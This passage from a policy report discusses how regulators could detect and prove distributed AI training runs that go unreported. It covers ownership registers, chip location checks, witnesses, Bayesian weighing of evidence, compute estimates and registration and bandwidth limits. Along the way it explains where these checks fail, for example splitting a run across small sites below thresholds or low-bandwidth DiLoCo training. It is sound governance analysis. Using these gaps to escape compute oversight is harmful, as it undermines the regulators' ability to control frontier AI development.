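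To establish common control, an investigator looks first at who owns the shares and then at who makes the decisions. On paper, for example, one individual owned all of Fortune Global. But The Wire China found that someone had set up the company's website with an email address belonging to Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that one of its suppliers had described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Both clues could have innocent explanations, since a business partner might help with a website and a supplier might be mistaken. An agency with legal powers could look for better evidence, such as who can sign for the bank accounts, who appoints the directors and who approves spending at both companies.

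Public registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, are of limited help. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 would have required most small companies in the United States to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the country. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners, except for American ones. If the company in the rented unit is American, there may be no federal record of who owns it.

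EU countries do keep such registers, but the Court of Justice struck down general public access to them in 2022. A 2024 directive gives authorities that deal with money laundering and financial crime direct access, and gives journalists and others with a legitimate interest in preventing those offences more limited access. It doesn't name AI regulators, which may need to ask another authority for help. The usual test for ownership is a stake of about 25 per cent, so a company with five equal owners may list only its senior managers, unless someone controls it in another way.

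A host may have information that the register lacks. A law firm's 2026 advisory, published on Mondaq, urges data centres to know which chips they house, who owns and uses them, and for what purpose, because American export controls can make even a foreign host liable. A data centre that follows this advice will have useful records, but the landlord of a rented unit probably won't.

### Chip registries and location checks

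A chip registry would make the reconciliation a legal duty, because owners would have to report every chip they acquired, transferred or retired. Rahman considers a registry especially effective against distributed runs, which need more chips than a single large site to achieve the same result. Its main weakness is that a run can combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones.

Location checks would help to keep a registry accurate. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

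d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the true distance is usually much shorter, and several servers can narrow the area further.

Rahman says that putting such checks on enough chips would "preclude distributed training", partly because the authorities could track down the nodes. That seems too optimistic for this method alone. It could show that a chip sold in Texas was not in Shenzhen, but it couldn't distinguish two rented units in the same city, and the authorities would need a reliable address from the registry to find either. It also wouldn't show whether the chips were working together. Rahman acknowledges that existing chips lack these mechanisms and that engineers can't add them later without suitable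 firmware (the basic software built into a device).

A related proposal would allow fast communication only within approved groups of chips. Rahman says this would block DiLoCo's communication, but DiLoCo needs so little bandwidth that a limit low enough to stop it would also interfere with ordinary internet use.

The Chip Security Act, still a bill in early December 2026, would make some tracking compulsory in the United States. Its original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export (TechRadar, *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*). A House committee approved the bill in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls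 in defense bill*, November 2026). On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to put it in the final version, but Congress had not yet passed that version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

Eastland describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so it would not apply to a rented unit in the United States whose owner bought the chips there. Nvidia has said it will require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report a chip's location for American government audits. That might help to check a foreign rental company's account, but not that of a small firm that says it uses its own chips for clients.

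### Insiders and other witnesses

A distributed run needs people to buy, install and maintain equipment at every site, so a larger network usually means more potential witnesses. If n people each have a probability q of reporting the run, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 2 per cent. Rahman's simulation of a 10²⁵ FLOP run has 34 nodes. If each node is a site with two workers, the chance is about 75 per cent. For a single site with two workers, it is 4 per cent.

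This calculation assumes all 68 people know something worth reporting. A technician may believe each site belongs to an ordinary customer, and one technician may serve many sites. If only five people know the machines are training one model, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and almost ready to use, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

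An insider may know little about the scheme he works for. One of the workers in Operation Gatekeeper relabelled boxes of Nvidia chips four or five times, according to O'Neill. He identified the man who hired him and described a group chat of 20 to 30 people, some with Chinese telephone numbers. He had seen videos about export restrictions and suspected that the work "was not a good thing", but nobody had told him its purpose, and he didn't know where the boxes went. A similar witness in a distributed run could lead a regulator to other sites and to whoever gave the orders, but the regulator would need someone closer to the organisers to prove what they intended.

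Such a witness could say who decided to train the model, how much computing they planned to use and whether the hosts knew, none of which can be learned by measuring a chip. Messages between the participants can support the testimony. In another smuggling case, the Justice Department quoted a group chat called "GPU Partnership" and said that the defendants had discussed "fake" corporate niceties to help their purchases go through. A similar chat about a training run could establish that the participants had a common plan, which matching traffic only suggests.

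Suppliers can also provide evidence. The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro alerted federal investigators to an attempt to buy 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips. A seller has less reason to report an ordinary domestic order for two servers, but may remember that several companies placed such orders through the same person.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay insiders to report illegal chip exports. An insider whose original information led to successful enforcement would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). The bill would also protect whistleblowers' identities and forbid employers from punishing them. It would cover a technician who reported that the 16 chips were being sent to China, but not one who reported that lawfully bought chips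 were part of an unreported training run.

Rahman recommends a parallel programme for unauthorised training. The size of the awards would depend on the penalties. At the same percentages, California's maximum penalty under SB 53 would yield $100,000 to $300,000 per violation, and nothing if the developer's revenue was too low for the penalty to apply. The EU's AI Act protects whistleblowers instead of paying them. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and that directive also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers.

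A witness who hopes for a reward or a lighter sentence has a reason to exaggerate. The broker in the Super Micro case, who has pleaded guilty to four counts, agreed to testify if prosecutors ask him to, and the defence will presumably question his motives. A regulator should therefore record a witness's account before showing them other evidence. If the witness names a site and the month it joined, and traffic records later confirm both, the account is much more credible. Witnesses are less reliable about how much computing the run used in total, unless they kept copies of its logs.

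### Why common ownership is not enough

Suppose the inspector finds that one person controls the company in the rented unit and the companies in nineteen similar units. The owner says they are twenty small businesses, each adapting models for its own clients, and the shared ownership doesn't contradict this. Joint training also doesn't require a common owner. INTELLECT-1, for example, was trained without one.

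Investigators can test the owner's explanation against client records, as they can with a single company. If the records account for the chips' time at all twenty sites, little capacity was left for a joint run. If all the money came from the owner and none of the companies can name a client, the explanation fails. The owner might still have been training twenty unrelated models, though, and only evidence that the sites exchanged updates or held the same merged parameters could rule that out.

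If the regulator has that evidence, knowing who owns the sites becomes much more useful. The owner most likely started the run, and someone who paid for all twenty sites will find it hard to claim they didn't know about the others.

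## Combining the evidence and calculating the size of the run

The company in the rented unit might have an innocent explanation for each piece of evidence, but a regulator can use probability theory to judge how much the evidence proves together. The regulator must calculate the size of the run separately, because it could be certain that the unit was part of a run and still not know whether the run had passed a legal threshold.

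### The base rate

The base rate is the share of comparable sites for which a claim is true, leaving aside the evidence about this particular site. *Relevance, Probative Value, and Preponderance of the Evidence* explains the idea to lawyers with an example from breast-cancer screening. One per cent of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of women without it. Of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it would test positive, so a woman who tests positive has only about an 8 per cent chance of having cancer.

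Suppose a country has 1,000 sites comparable with the unit in the invented case. Five belong to one distributed run, 195 train models independently, and 800 do no training. These numbers are assumptions, since nobody has counted such sites. An agency measures all of them with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which in tests recognised 98.90 per cent of training and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Those rates are for 30-second windows, and the calculation assumes that they also apply to decisions about whole sites.

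| | In the run | Training on their own account | Not training | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 5 | 195 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Flagged as training | 4.9 | 192.9 | 24.5 | 222.3 |

A flagged site is about 89 per cent likely to be training, but only about 2 per cent likely to belong to the run.

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.39 per cent of the recordings their classifier labelled as training were labelled correctly. That figure is higher than 89 per cent because 867 of their 1,404 recordings were of training. If only ten of the 1,000 sites were training, and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, only a quarter of the sites it flagged would actually be training.

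The user can also change how readily the classifier labels work as training. Suppose a more sensitive setting caught 99.9 per cent of training sites but wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the other sites. An agency choosing where to send inspectors might prefer that setting, even though only 62 per cent of the flagged sites would be training. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* raises the same concern about forensic comparisons such as fingerprint matching. A court should therefore be told which setting the expert used.

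In the invented case, the label adds almost no evidence because the company already admits that it trains models. Five of the 200 sites that train models are in the run, so the admission alone gives a probability of 2.5 per cent that this site is one of them.

### Adding the traffic and the stored model

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, an analyst first expresses the base rate as odds. Five sites are in the run and 995 are not, so the odds are 5 to 995, or about 1 to 199. Each new piece of evidence then changes the odds:

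odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

*Using Bayesian networks to guide the assessment of new evidence* applies this rule to a criminal appeal, and *Quantitative evaluation of the results of digital forensic investigations* discusses how it applies to evidence from computers.

The alternative to "in the run" has to include every site outside the run, including those that train something else. The classifier would label 217.3 of these 995 sites, or 21.8 per cent, as training, so the likelihood ratio for a training label is 0.989 ÷ 0.218, or about 4.5. Considering only the sites that train nothing is a mistake that statisticians call a false dichotomy. An analyst who made it would calculate a ratio of 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or 32, and conclude that the site was 14 per cent likely to be in the run instead of 2 per cent.

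Next, the agency finds that the unit's traffic matches that of a known node. This example assumes that the chance of a match is 0.8 if the unit is in the run, since relays or irregular exchanges could hide some connections, and 0.02 if it is not. Inspectors then find the same model at both sites. The assumed chance of this is 0.9 if the unit is in the run and 0.001 if it is not, but the 0.001 rises to 0.3 if both sites started from the same public model and the analyst can establish only that their models are related. No study has measured any of these probabilities.

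| Evidence, added in order | Chance if in the run | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the unit is in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.5 per cent |
| Training label | 0.989 | 0.218 | 4.5 | 2.2 per cent |
| Matching traffic | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 48 per cent |
| Matching model, unpublished | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 99.9 per cent |
| Or: related model, shared public base | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 73 per cent |

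If 2 per cent of unconnected sites have matching traffic, about 20 of the 995 unconnected sites would match by chance, and four sites in the run would match. On the traffic alone, the probability that a matching site belongs to the run is therefore about 17 per cent. A lawyer might wrongly argue that it is 98 per cent because only 2 per cent of unconnected sites match.

The calculation also has to include evidence that favours the company. If the agency looked for matching traffic and found none, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.2. Finding an unpublished model at both sites would then bring the probability to 81 per cent instead of 99.9.

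### How much depends on the base rate

The assumption that five sites in 1,000 belong to the run is the easiest to attack, so the regulator should repeat the calculation with other values. The table holds the number of sites doing training constant at 200 in every 1,000.

| Sites in the run, per 10,000 | After the label and the traffic | With a matching unpublished model | With a related model and a shared public base |
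|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 per cent | 94 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 10 | 15 per cent | 99.4 per cent | 35 per cent |
| 50 | 48 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 73 per cent |
| 500 | 92 per cent | 99.99 per cent | 97 per cent |

A matching unpublished model leads to much the same conclusion whether distributed runs are common or very rare. When the two sites share a public base model, the conclusion depends almost entirely on how common distributed runs are, which nobody knows. In that case, the regulator should look for better evidence, such as identical checkpoints from several rounds, instead of arguing about whether 73 per cent is enough.

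The right base rate also depends on how the agency learned of the unit. If an inspector chose it at random from a list of businesses with accelerators, the other businesses on the list are a fair comparison. If a technician named it as part of a run, the fair comparison is other sites that technicians have named, and a much larger share of those may be part of a run. The agency can include the tip in the base rate or treat it as a separate piece of evidence, but not both.

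### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already considered. Sally Clark was convicted in England of murdering her two baby sons, and an appeal court quashed the conviction in 2003. At her trial, a medical witness put the chance of an unexplained cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,500. As Dawid (2008) explains, the witness assumed that one such death made a second no more likely, so the chance of two was calculated by multiplying the figure by itself, which gave 1 in 73 million. But children in one family share genes and a home, so the deaths might have had a common cause.

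A regulator could make the same mistake with traffic. Suppose the internet provider's records and the log on the unit's own router both show the matching exchanges. Both record the same events, so an analyst who multiplied the odds by 40 for each would wrongly get a probability of 97 per cent instead of 48. The second record is useful mainly because it makes a recording error less likely. An electricity bill and a classifier that uses power readings overlap in a similar way, since both depend on the electricity the chips draw.

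The overlap is harder to notice when one innocent explanation accounts for two different kinds of evidence. A firm that backs up its work to a second office would produce both matching traffic and matching models. The figure of 0.001 must therefore be the chance of a matching model among only those unconnected sites that already have matching traffic. If a quarter of those sites were storing each other's backups, the likelihood ratio for the model would fall from 900 to 3.6, and the final probability from 99.9 to 77 per cent. Inspectors need to rule out a backup by comparing the optimiser states before they use the 0.001 figure.

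### Whether a court should hear the numbers

Only a minority of legal scholars believe that courts should use probability theory to evaluate evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, attacked "trial by mathematics" in 1971, warning that the "overbearing impressiveness" of numbers tends to "dwarf" other evidence (quoted in LLRX's *Calculating Justice*, 2013). The invented case illustrates his concern, because a judge who hears "99.9 per cent" may take it for a measurement although, of the figures behind it, only the classifier's error rates come from experiments.

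In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, the mathematician Meester (2019) responds to two attempts to analyse a Dutch case this way. He argues that calculating a probability for a whole case is not feasible, and sees serious problems in putting numbers on the separate probabilities and the starting odds. Another objection is to relying on evidence that is only statistical. If one company runs most of the buses in a town and an unidentified bus injures someone, that company is probably responsible, but many people would think it wrong to hold it liable based only on its share of the buses. Similarly, the 89 per cent chance that a flagged site is training depends partly on what other companies do with their chips.

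The reply reported in LLRX is that forensic science already depends on data, so courts need to make sure the mathematics is sound. The base rate would still matter if the calculation were kept out of court, and a judge who heard only that the classifier recognises 98.9 per cent of training would probably overestimate what a positive result means. Even Meester accepts that this kind of reasoning helps people avoid false dichotomies and notice when pieces of evidence depend on one another.

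The objection about invented numbers is also weaker for some results than for others. With five sites in 1,000 in the run, a matching unpublished model keeps the probability above 95 per cent unless the chance of an innocent match exceeds about 4 per cent, which is more than 40 times the assumed figure. An expert could defend the claim that the chance is below 4 per cent without claiming to know the exact number.

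An agency can use the whole calculation to decide what to investigate next. In court, its expert should give the measured error rates, explain which innocent explanations the tests ruled out, and leave the final probability to the judge. *A Bayesian network approach to the database search problem in criminal proceedings* points out that Western legal systems let the judge or jury decide how much weight to give evidence. Whatever probability the agency calculates, a European fine would depend mainly on whether a plausible innocent explanation remains, such as a shared public base model.

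### Calculating the total from the hardware

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate training computing. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP a second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the work achieves. The Commission's own example puts an H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP a second, so the 16 chips in the unit can perform 15,824 trillion. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would perform this much in 100 days:

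15,824 × 10¹² × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10²² FLOP

A run would need about 183 such nodes to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, but the number depends heavily on utilisation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), puts typical utilisation for language models between 20 and 60 per cent. The run would need 366 nodes at 20 per cent and 122 at 60 per cent.

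When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission's method is to calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results. For a distributed run, the regulator would need the number of chips, the dates and the utilisation for every node. Twenty nodes like the unit, if proven to be part of the run, would account for only 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 11 per cent of the threshold.

The estimate also depends on the number format. Chips such as the H100 work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally, so an inspector who wrongly assumed 16-bit training might miss half the total. Where one chip runs jobs in different formats and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, although this may overestimate the computing. That is a sensible way to decide who should report a model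 but a poor way to prove a breach, because a court would give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

Hardware records can also overstate the total when a training program saves memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again later. The Commission does not require providers to count the repeated work. If a program repeats the entire forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so an estimate based on how busy the chips were would be a third too high.

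### Calculating the total from the model

The Commission's architecture-based method uses the 6 × N × D formula from the beginning of this report. If inspectors have copied a checkpoint with 100 billion parameters, and its records show that the whole run has processed 17 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This calculation doesn't require the regulator to find the other 182 nodes, or even to know how many there were.

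The formula requires the token count for the whole run, but one node's log may record only the text that node processed. If 183 nodes had shared the work equally, the unit's log would show about 93 billion tokens, and the formula would give 5.6 × 10²² FLOP. That is close to what 16 H100s can do in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, so the log and the hardware would support each other. This match would also suggest that the unit had spent nearly all its time on this model, leaving little for client work.

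An inspector should also check whether the token count is the number already processed or the number planned. The planned number may be enough to trigger the provider's duty to notify the Commission, but it doesn't show that the model has passed the threshold.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. If the model in the example used 10 billion of its 100 billion parameters per token, the total would fall to 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Fine-tuning that leaves most parameters frozen takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of six, so the full formula would overstate the client's computation by half.

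The formula can also underestimate the computing used. It leaves out some of the computation needed to process long texts, though the effect is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6 per cent. The formula also omits any computing used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which the Commission may count. If the run began with the parameters of an existing model, the Commission adds the computing used to train that model, although its one-third rule determines whether a new developer becomes the provider.

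### When the two methods disagree

| | Hardware-based method | Architecture-based method |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Chips, dates and utilisation at every node | Active parameters and tokens for the whole run |
| Where a regulator might get it | Invoices, provider records, inspections | One checkpoint with its training records |
| Main risk of overestimating | Counting idle time or unrelated jobs | Counting inactive parameters or planned tokens |
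| Main risk of underestimating | Missing nodes | Missing work outside the main training |

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation. It is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require a developer to reveal its model's design. Those advantages matter when a known developer reports its own run. But a regulator who has found one node of an unreported run doesn't have access to most of the hardware, and may find the model's design on a disk at the site.

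If both estimates are available, Erben and colleagues suggest taking their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average is. For estimates a and b, it is

2ab ÷ (a + b)

Suppose the estimate from the hardware is 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the estimate from the model is 0.75 × 10²⁵. Their ordinary average is 1.08 × 10²⁵, above the threshold, but their harmonic mean is 0.98 × 10²⁵, just below it. A court would be unlikely to impose a fine that depended on the choice of average.

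Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two. They treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A smaller difference might be an honest error, and even a perfect match wouldn't rule out fraud, since a provider could falsify both sets of figures.

In the invented case, the checkpoint represents more than 180 times as much computing as the unit could have done in 100 days. No plausible error in the utilisation estimate could account for that difference, so other chips must have done most of the work. If the model is unpublished, this supports the claim that other nodes took part, though the unit might also have received a partly trained model from someone else. If the company downloaded a public model, an inspector should expect a difference this large.

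The Commission accepts a provider's estimate if the provider's best judgement is that it is accurate to within 30 per cent. The total of 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP is only 2 per cent above the threshold. A provider that had estimated 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith would have been within the margin and could argue that it was not negligent. The margin is a rule for providers, not a standard of proof, but a cautious regulator could apply it to its own estimate. The estimate would then have to be at least 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP to stay above 10²⁵ after a 30 per cent reduction. That would take about 24 trillion tokens instead of 17, or 262 nodes instead of 183.

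### Runs that nobody declared

Erben and colleagues treat undeclared and under-reported runs as separate problems. For undeclared runs, they suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that regulators map large clusters, using public announcements, disclosure rules and records of chip sales. Satellite images and energy monitoring would be a last resort. They consider this feasible because few organisations have enough computing to pass the threshold and most of that computing is in a few places.

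A distributed run weakens that assumption. None of the 183 units would appear on a map of large clusters. Together they would contain 2,928 H100s, which might stand out in sales records if one buyer had ordered them all. Jurisdiction is another difficulty, since Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe.

They also suggest that a regulator could estimate the computing used to train a finished model from its test scores, since larger training runs generally produce more capable models. This does not require finding any hardware, but it is imprecise because training methods improve. For example, a regulator that used Llama 2 70B as its reference point would have overestimated the computing behind Covenant-72B, which has a similar MMLU score, by about 75 per cent. Test scores could justify questioning whoever released a model, but they could not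 show that its training had narrowly passed a threshold.

### What the evidence proves in the invented case

Suppose the inspector has all the favourable evidence described above: a training label, matching traffic, identical unpublished checkpoints from several rounds with different optimiser states, a log of 93 billion tokens processed at the unit, and records of 17 trillion tokens for the whole run.

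| Fact to prove | Evidence | Standard it would probably meet |
|---|---|---|
| The node did work that counts towards training the model | The checkpoints, and a token log consistent with the hardware | A European fine, if the log is genuine |
| Other nodes did work for the same model | Identical unpublished checkpoints at two sites, and far more computing than one unit could do | A European fine; with only a related model and a shared public base, an inquiry |
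| The total exceeds the legal threshold | An estimate 2 per cent above 10²⁵ FLOP | An inquiry |
| A particular person is the provider | None | None |
| The law applies to that person | None about where anyone will supply the model | None |
| The person acted intentionally or negligently | None | None |

California's Attorney General would face a lower standard of proof, but the run has reached only a tenth of SB 53's threshold. In Europe, a few more months of training would remove the doubt about the total, but the Commission still wouldn't know who the provider is and so couldn't fine it.

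## Rules that reduce what has to be proved

Legislators could avoid some of these difficulties by basing a duty on facts an inspector can establish at one site, such as how many chips it holds or whether it keeps a log.

### Registering every site above a low limit

A registration rule makes it a breach to hold unregistered hardware. The inspector counts the chips, looks up their specifications and checks the register, but does not have to prove what the chips computed. Scher and colleagues propose that each country update its register of sites above the limit they propose at least every 90 days. Some owners would have to move their chips to a larger, monitored data centre and use them remotely.

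The original limit of 16 H100-equivalents measured only speed. In April 2026, MIRI added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, and the agreement now covers any site that exceeds either limit. In ordinary DiLoCo every node holds the whole model, so a node with little memory must either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or share a larger one with other nodes over a slow connection. The table, which uses Rahman's figures, shows that some chips have a lot of memory for their speed.

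| Hardware at one site | H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered by the speed limit | Covered since the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | No | No |
| 16 GH200s | 16 | 2,304 GB | No | Yes |
| 50 A100s | 15.8 | 4,000 GB | No | Yes |
| 24 A100s | 7.6 | 1,920 GB | No | Yes |

Rahman estimates that the change reduces the largest model an unregistered node can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost roughly 50 per cent more. MIRI's post, which summarised the research before it was published, also gives the fivefold figure but says the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secret frontier-scale training. The two cost estimates may refer to runs of different sizes. Rahman's estimate is later and more specific, but it comes from a simulator whose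 main efficiency factors rest on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model. The extra nodes may matter more than the added cost, since each one adds records and potential witnesses.

The change does not affect the unit in the invented case, which is exactly at both limits. With one more chip, the unit would be in breach merely by being undeclared, but as it stands, the inspector still has to connect it with another site.

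Scher and colleagues say the limit may have to fall, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents, which would cover the unit. But smaller sites are harder to find. The researchers think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to locate, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Many more honest owners would therefore comply under a lower limit, but inspectors would still have to find the dishonest ones. The rule is most useful after an inspector has found a site.

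### Duties to keep records

A law could also require operators to log each job's customer, chips, hours and connections with other sites. If the log were missing, the regulator could impose a fixed penalty, or a court could draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the log would have hurt the operator's case.

Existing American law would not be enough. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court may presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. The rule also doesn't cover a log that never existed, so legislators would have to create the duty to keep logs and specify the consequences of breaching it.

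Scher and colleagues include two milder provisions of this kind. Their technical body may refuse permission for a training run if it can't get enough access to the data. Broken or discarded chips count as working until the body has arranged certification of their destruction, so a country can't explain a shortage by saying it threw them away.

An adverse inference can fill gaps only in what the missing log would have recorded. Suppose the company in the rented unit has no log for 100 days. A court might assume that its 16 chips spent all 100 days training an undisclosed model, but they would have supplied only about 0.5 per cent of the computation needed to reach the European threshold, and the missing log would not be evidence of what happened at other sites. A fixed penalty avoids this problem, but it has to be large enough that the operator of a big run would rather produce the log than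 pay.

Job schedulers already record much of this information, so keeping it should cost a small firm little. The greater risk is to customers, because a detailed log could reveal what they are developing. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024) that compute providers can verify how much computing a developer used without breaching its confidentiality. A log limited to amounts, times and connections would preserve that confidentiality. It would also be fairer to a host whose customer uses confidential computing, since the host can't see which model the chips are training.

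### An offence of splitting the work

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and two rules stop people from avoiding the report by splitting the money. A Treasury regulation requires a bank to add together cash transactions on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. This rule applies whatever the customer intended. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes it an offence to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement.

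An aggregation rule for AI could count all the accelerators one person controls, wherever they are. One owner's twenty units with 16 H100s each would then count as 320 chips and need registration. Common ownership would be enough to prove a breach, even though it is weak evidence of joint training. The rule would also cover a firm with twenty genuine branches, though registration alone would not be much of a burden. It would miss a decentralised run, because the contributors' chips have different owners.

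A structuring offence is harder to prove because it depends on purpose. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it and the banks had to report large cash transactions, so he went to several banks and bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each (Pomeroy-Murphy, *Ratzlaf v. United States*). Nobody doubted that he wanted to avoid the reports, but the penalty at the time applied to a person "willfully violating" the ban, and appeal courts disagreed about whether that required him to know that splitting the money was illegal.

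In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that prosecutors had to prove the defendant knew that structuring, or splitting cash transactions to avoid a bank's report, was a crime. Justice Ginsburg's opinion noted that people may do this for reasons other than hiding a crime, such as a fear that the report will attract burglars. Later that year, Congress gave the offence its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". The current text, in FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to "whoever violates this section" and allows up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the report, but no longer that the defendant knew structuring was a crime.

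The dispute matters for AI because developers also have ordinary reasons to split training, including a shortage of electricity at any one site. A law modelled on the present American offence would require proof that the operator knew of the AI threshold and divided the work to stay below it. A rack of chips provides almost no evidence of that, though cloud records might provide more. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to track customers' chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. If a customer received such a warning and moved the rest of the job to a competing company the next day, the case would closely resemble Ratzlaf.

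Someone would still have to notice the move, which is hard unless cloud companies share information about their customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim also suggest that a government team carry out spot checks.

A structuring offence could apply to a person who arranged the split but will never place the model on the market, and it could cover attempts, as the American offence does. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the parts belonged to one run, so the offence is mainly useful for punishing deliberate evasion once other evidence has connected the sites.

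### Presumptions against the operator

When a law sets a presumption, the regulator proves one fact and the accused must disprove another. The EU's AI Act does this for a model's capabilities. Scher and colleagues go further and assume that unauthorised AI development beyond their training limits aims at artificial superintelligence, so the accuser need not prove a motive. A law could similarly presume that a site belongs to a distributed run unless the operator shows otherwise.

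The leading European case on such rules is *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. Amosi Salabiaku collected a trunk at a Paris airport that contained cannabis, and said he had mistaken it for a parcel he was expecting. A French appeal court cleared him of importing drugs but upheld his conviction for smuggling under customs law, which presumed that whoever possessed the goods was responsible. The European Court found no violation, because the French courts had weighed the evidence instead of applying the presumption automatically.

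Under *Salabiaku v France*, presumptions in criminal law must stay "within reasonable limits", which depend on what is at stake and must preserve the rights of the defence. The European Court of Human Rights again found no violation of the presumption of innocence in *Pham Hoang v France* (1992). These limits would probably also apply to large fines under the AI Act. The Court has treated a heavy competition fine as criminal for this purpose, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives the presumption of innocence the same meaning as the European Convention on Human Rights does.

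A presumption based only on possession of 16 accelerators would be hard to defend. In the earlier example, five of 1,000 comparable sites belonged to a run, so the presumption would be wrong for 995 of them. If it also required matching traffic, it would still be wrong about five times in six. The chips are also legal and common, unlike what Salabiaku possessed, which nobody may lawfully import.

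A presumption is easier to justify after the regulator has proved that two sites hold the same unpublished model. The law could then require the operators to say who organised the run and how much computing it had used, the facts inspectors find hardest to establish. An organiser should be able to answer, but a volunteer may not know the total, so the law should require hosts to produce only what they reasonably can, such as their own logs, payments and messages. Even this would be hard on a small firm that had lost its records.

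### Limits on the connections between chips

Regulators could also cap how much data machines exchange, so that exceeding the cap would be a breach whatever the machines were computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this as a way to let a data centre run models but not train them. They estimate that each node needs to exchange about 100 gigabytes a second to train a 671-billion-parameter model conventionally, compared with about one megabyte a second to run it.

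The experiment used two machines with two A100s each. Conventional training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of about 700 kilobytes. Training with DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second and set off the alarm.

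The real runs described earlier would also have exceeded the limit. An INTELLECT-1 node sent an average of about 6.7 megabytes a second over a day, and a Covenant-72B node sent about 1.5. At 1 megabyte a second, downloading one round's updates for Covenant-72B could take ten hours.

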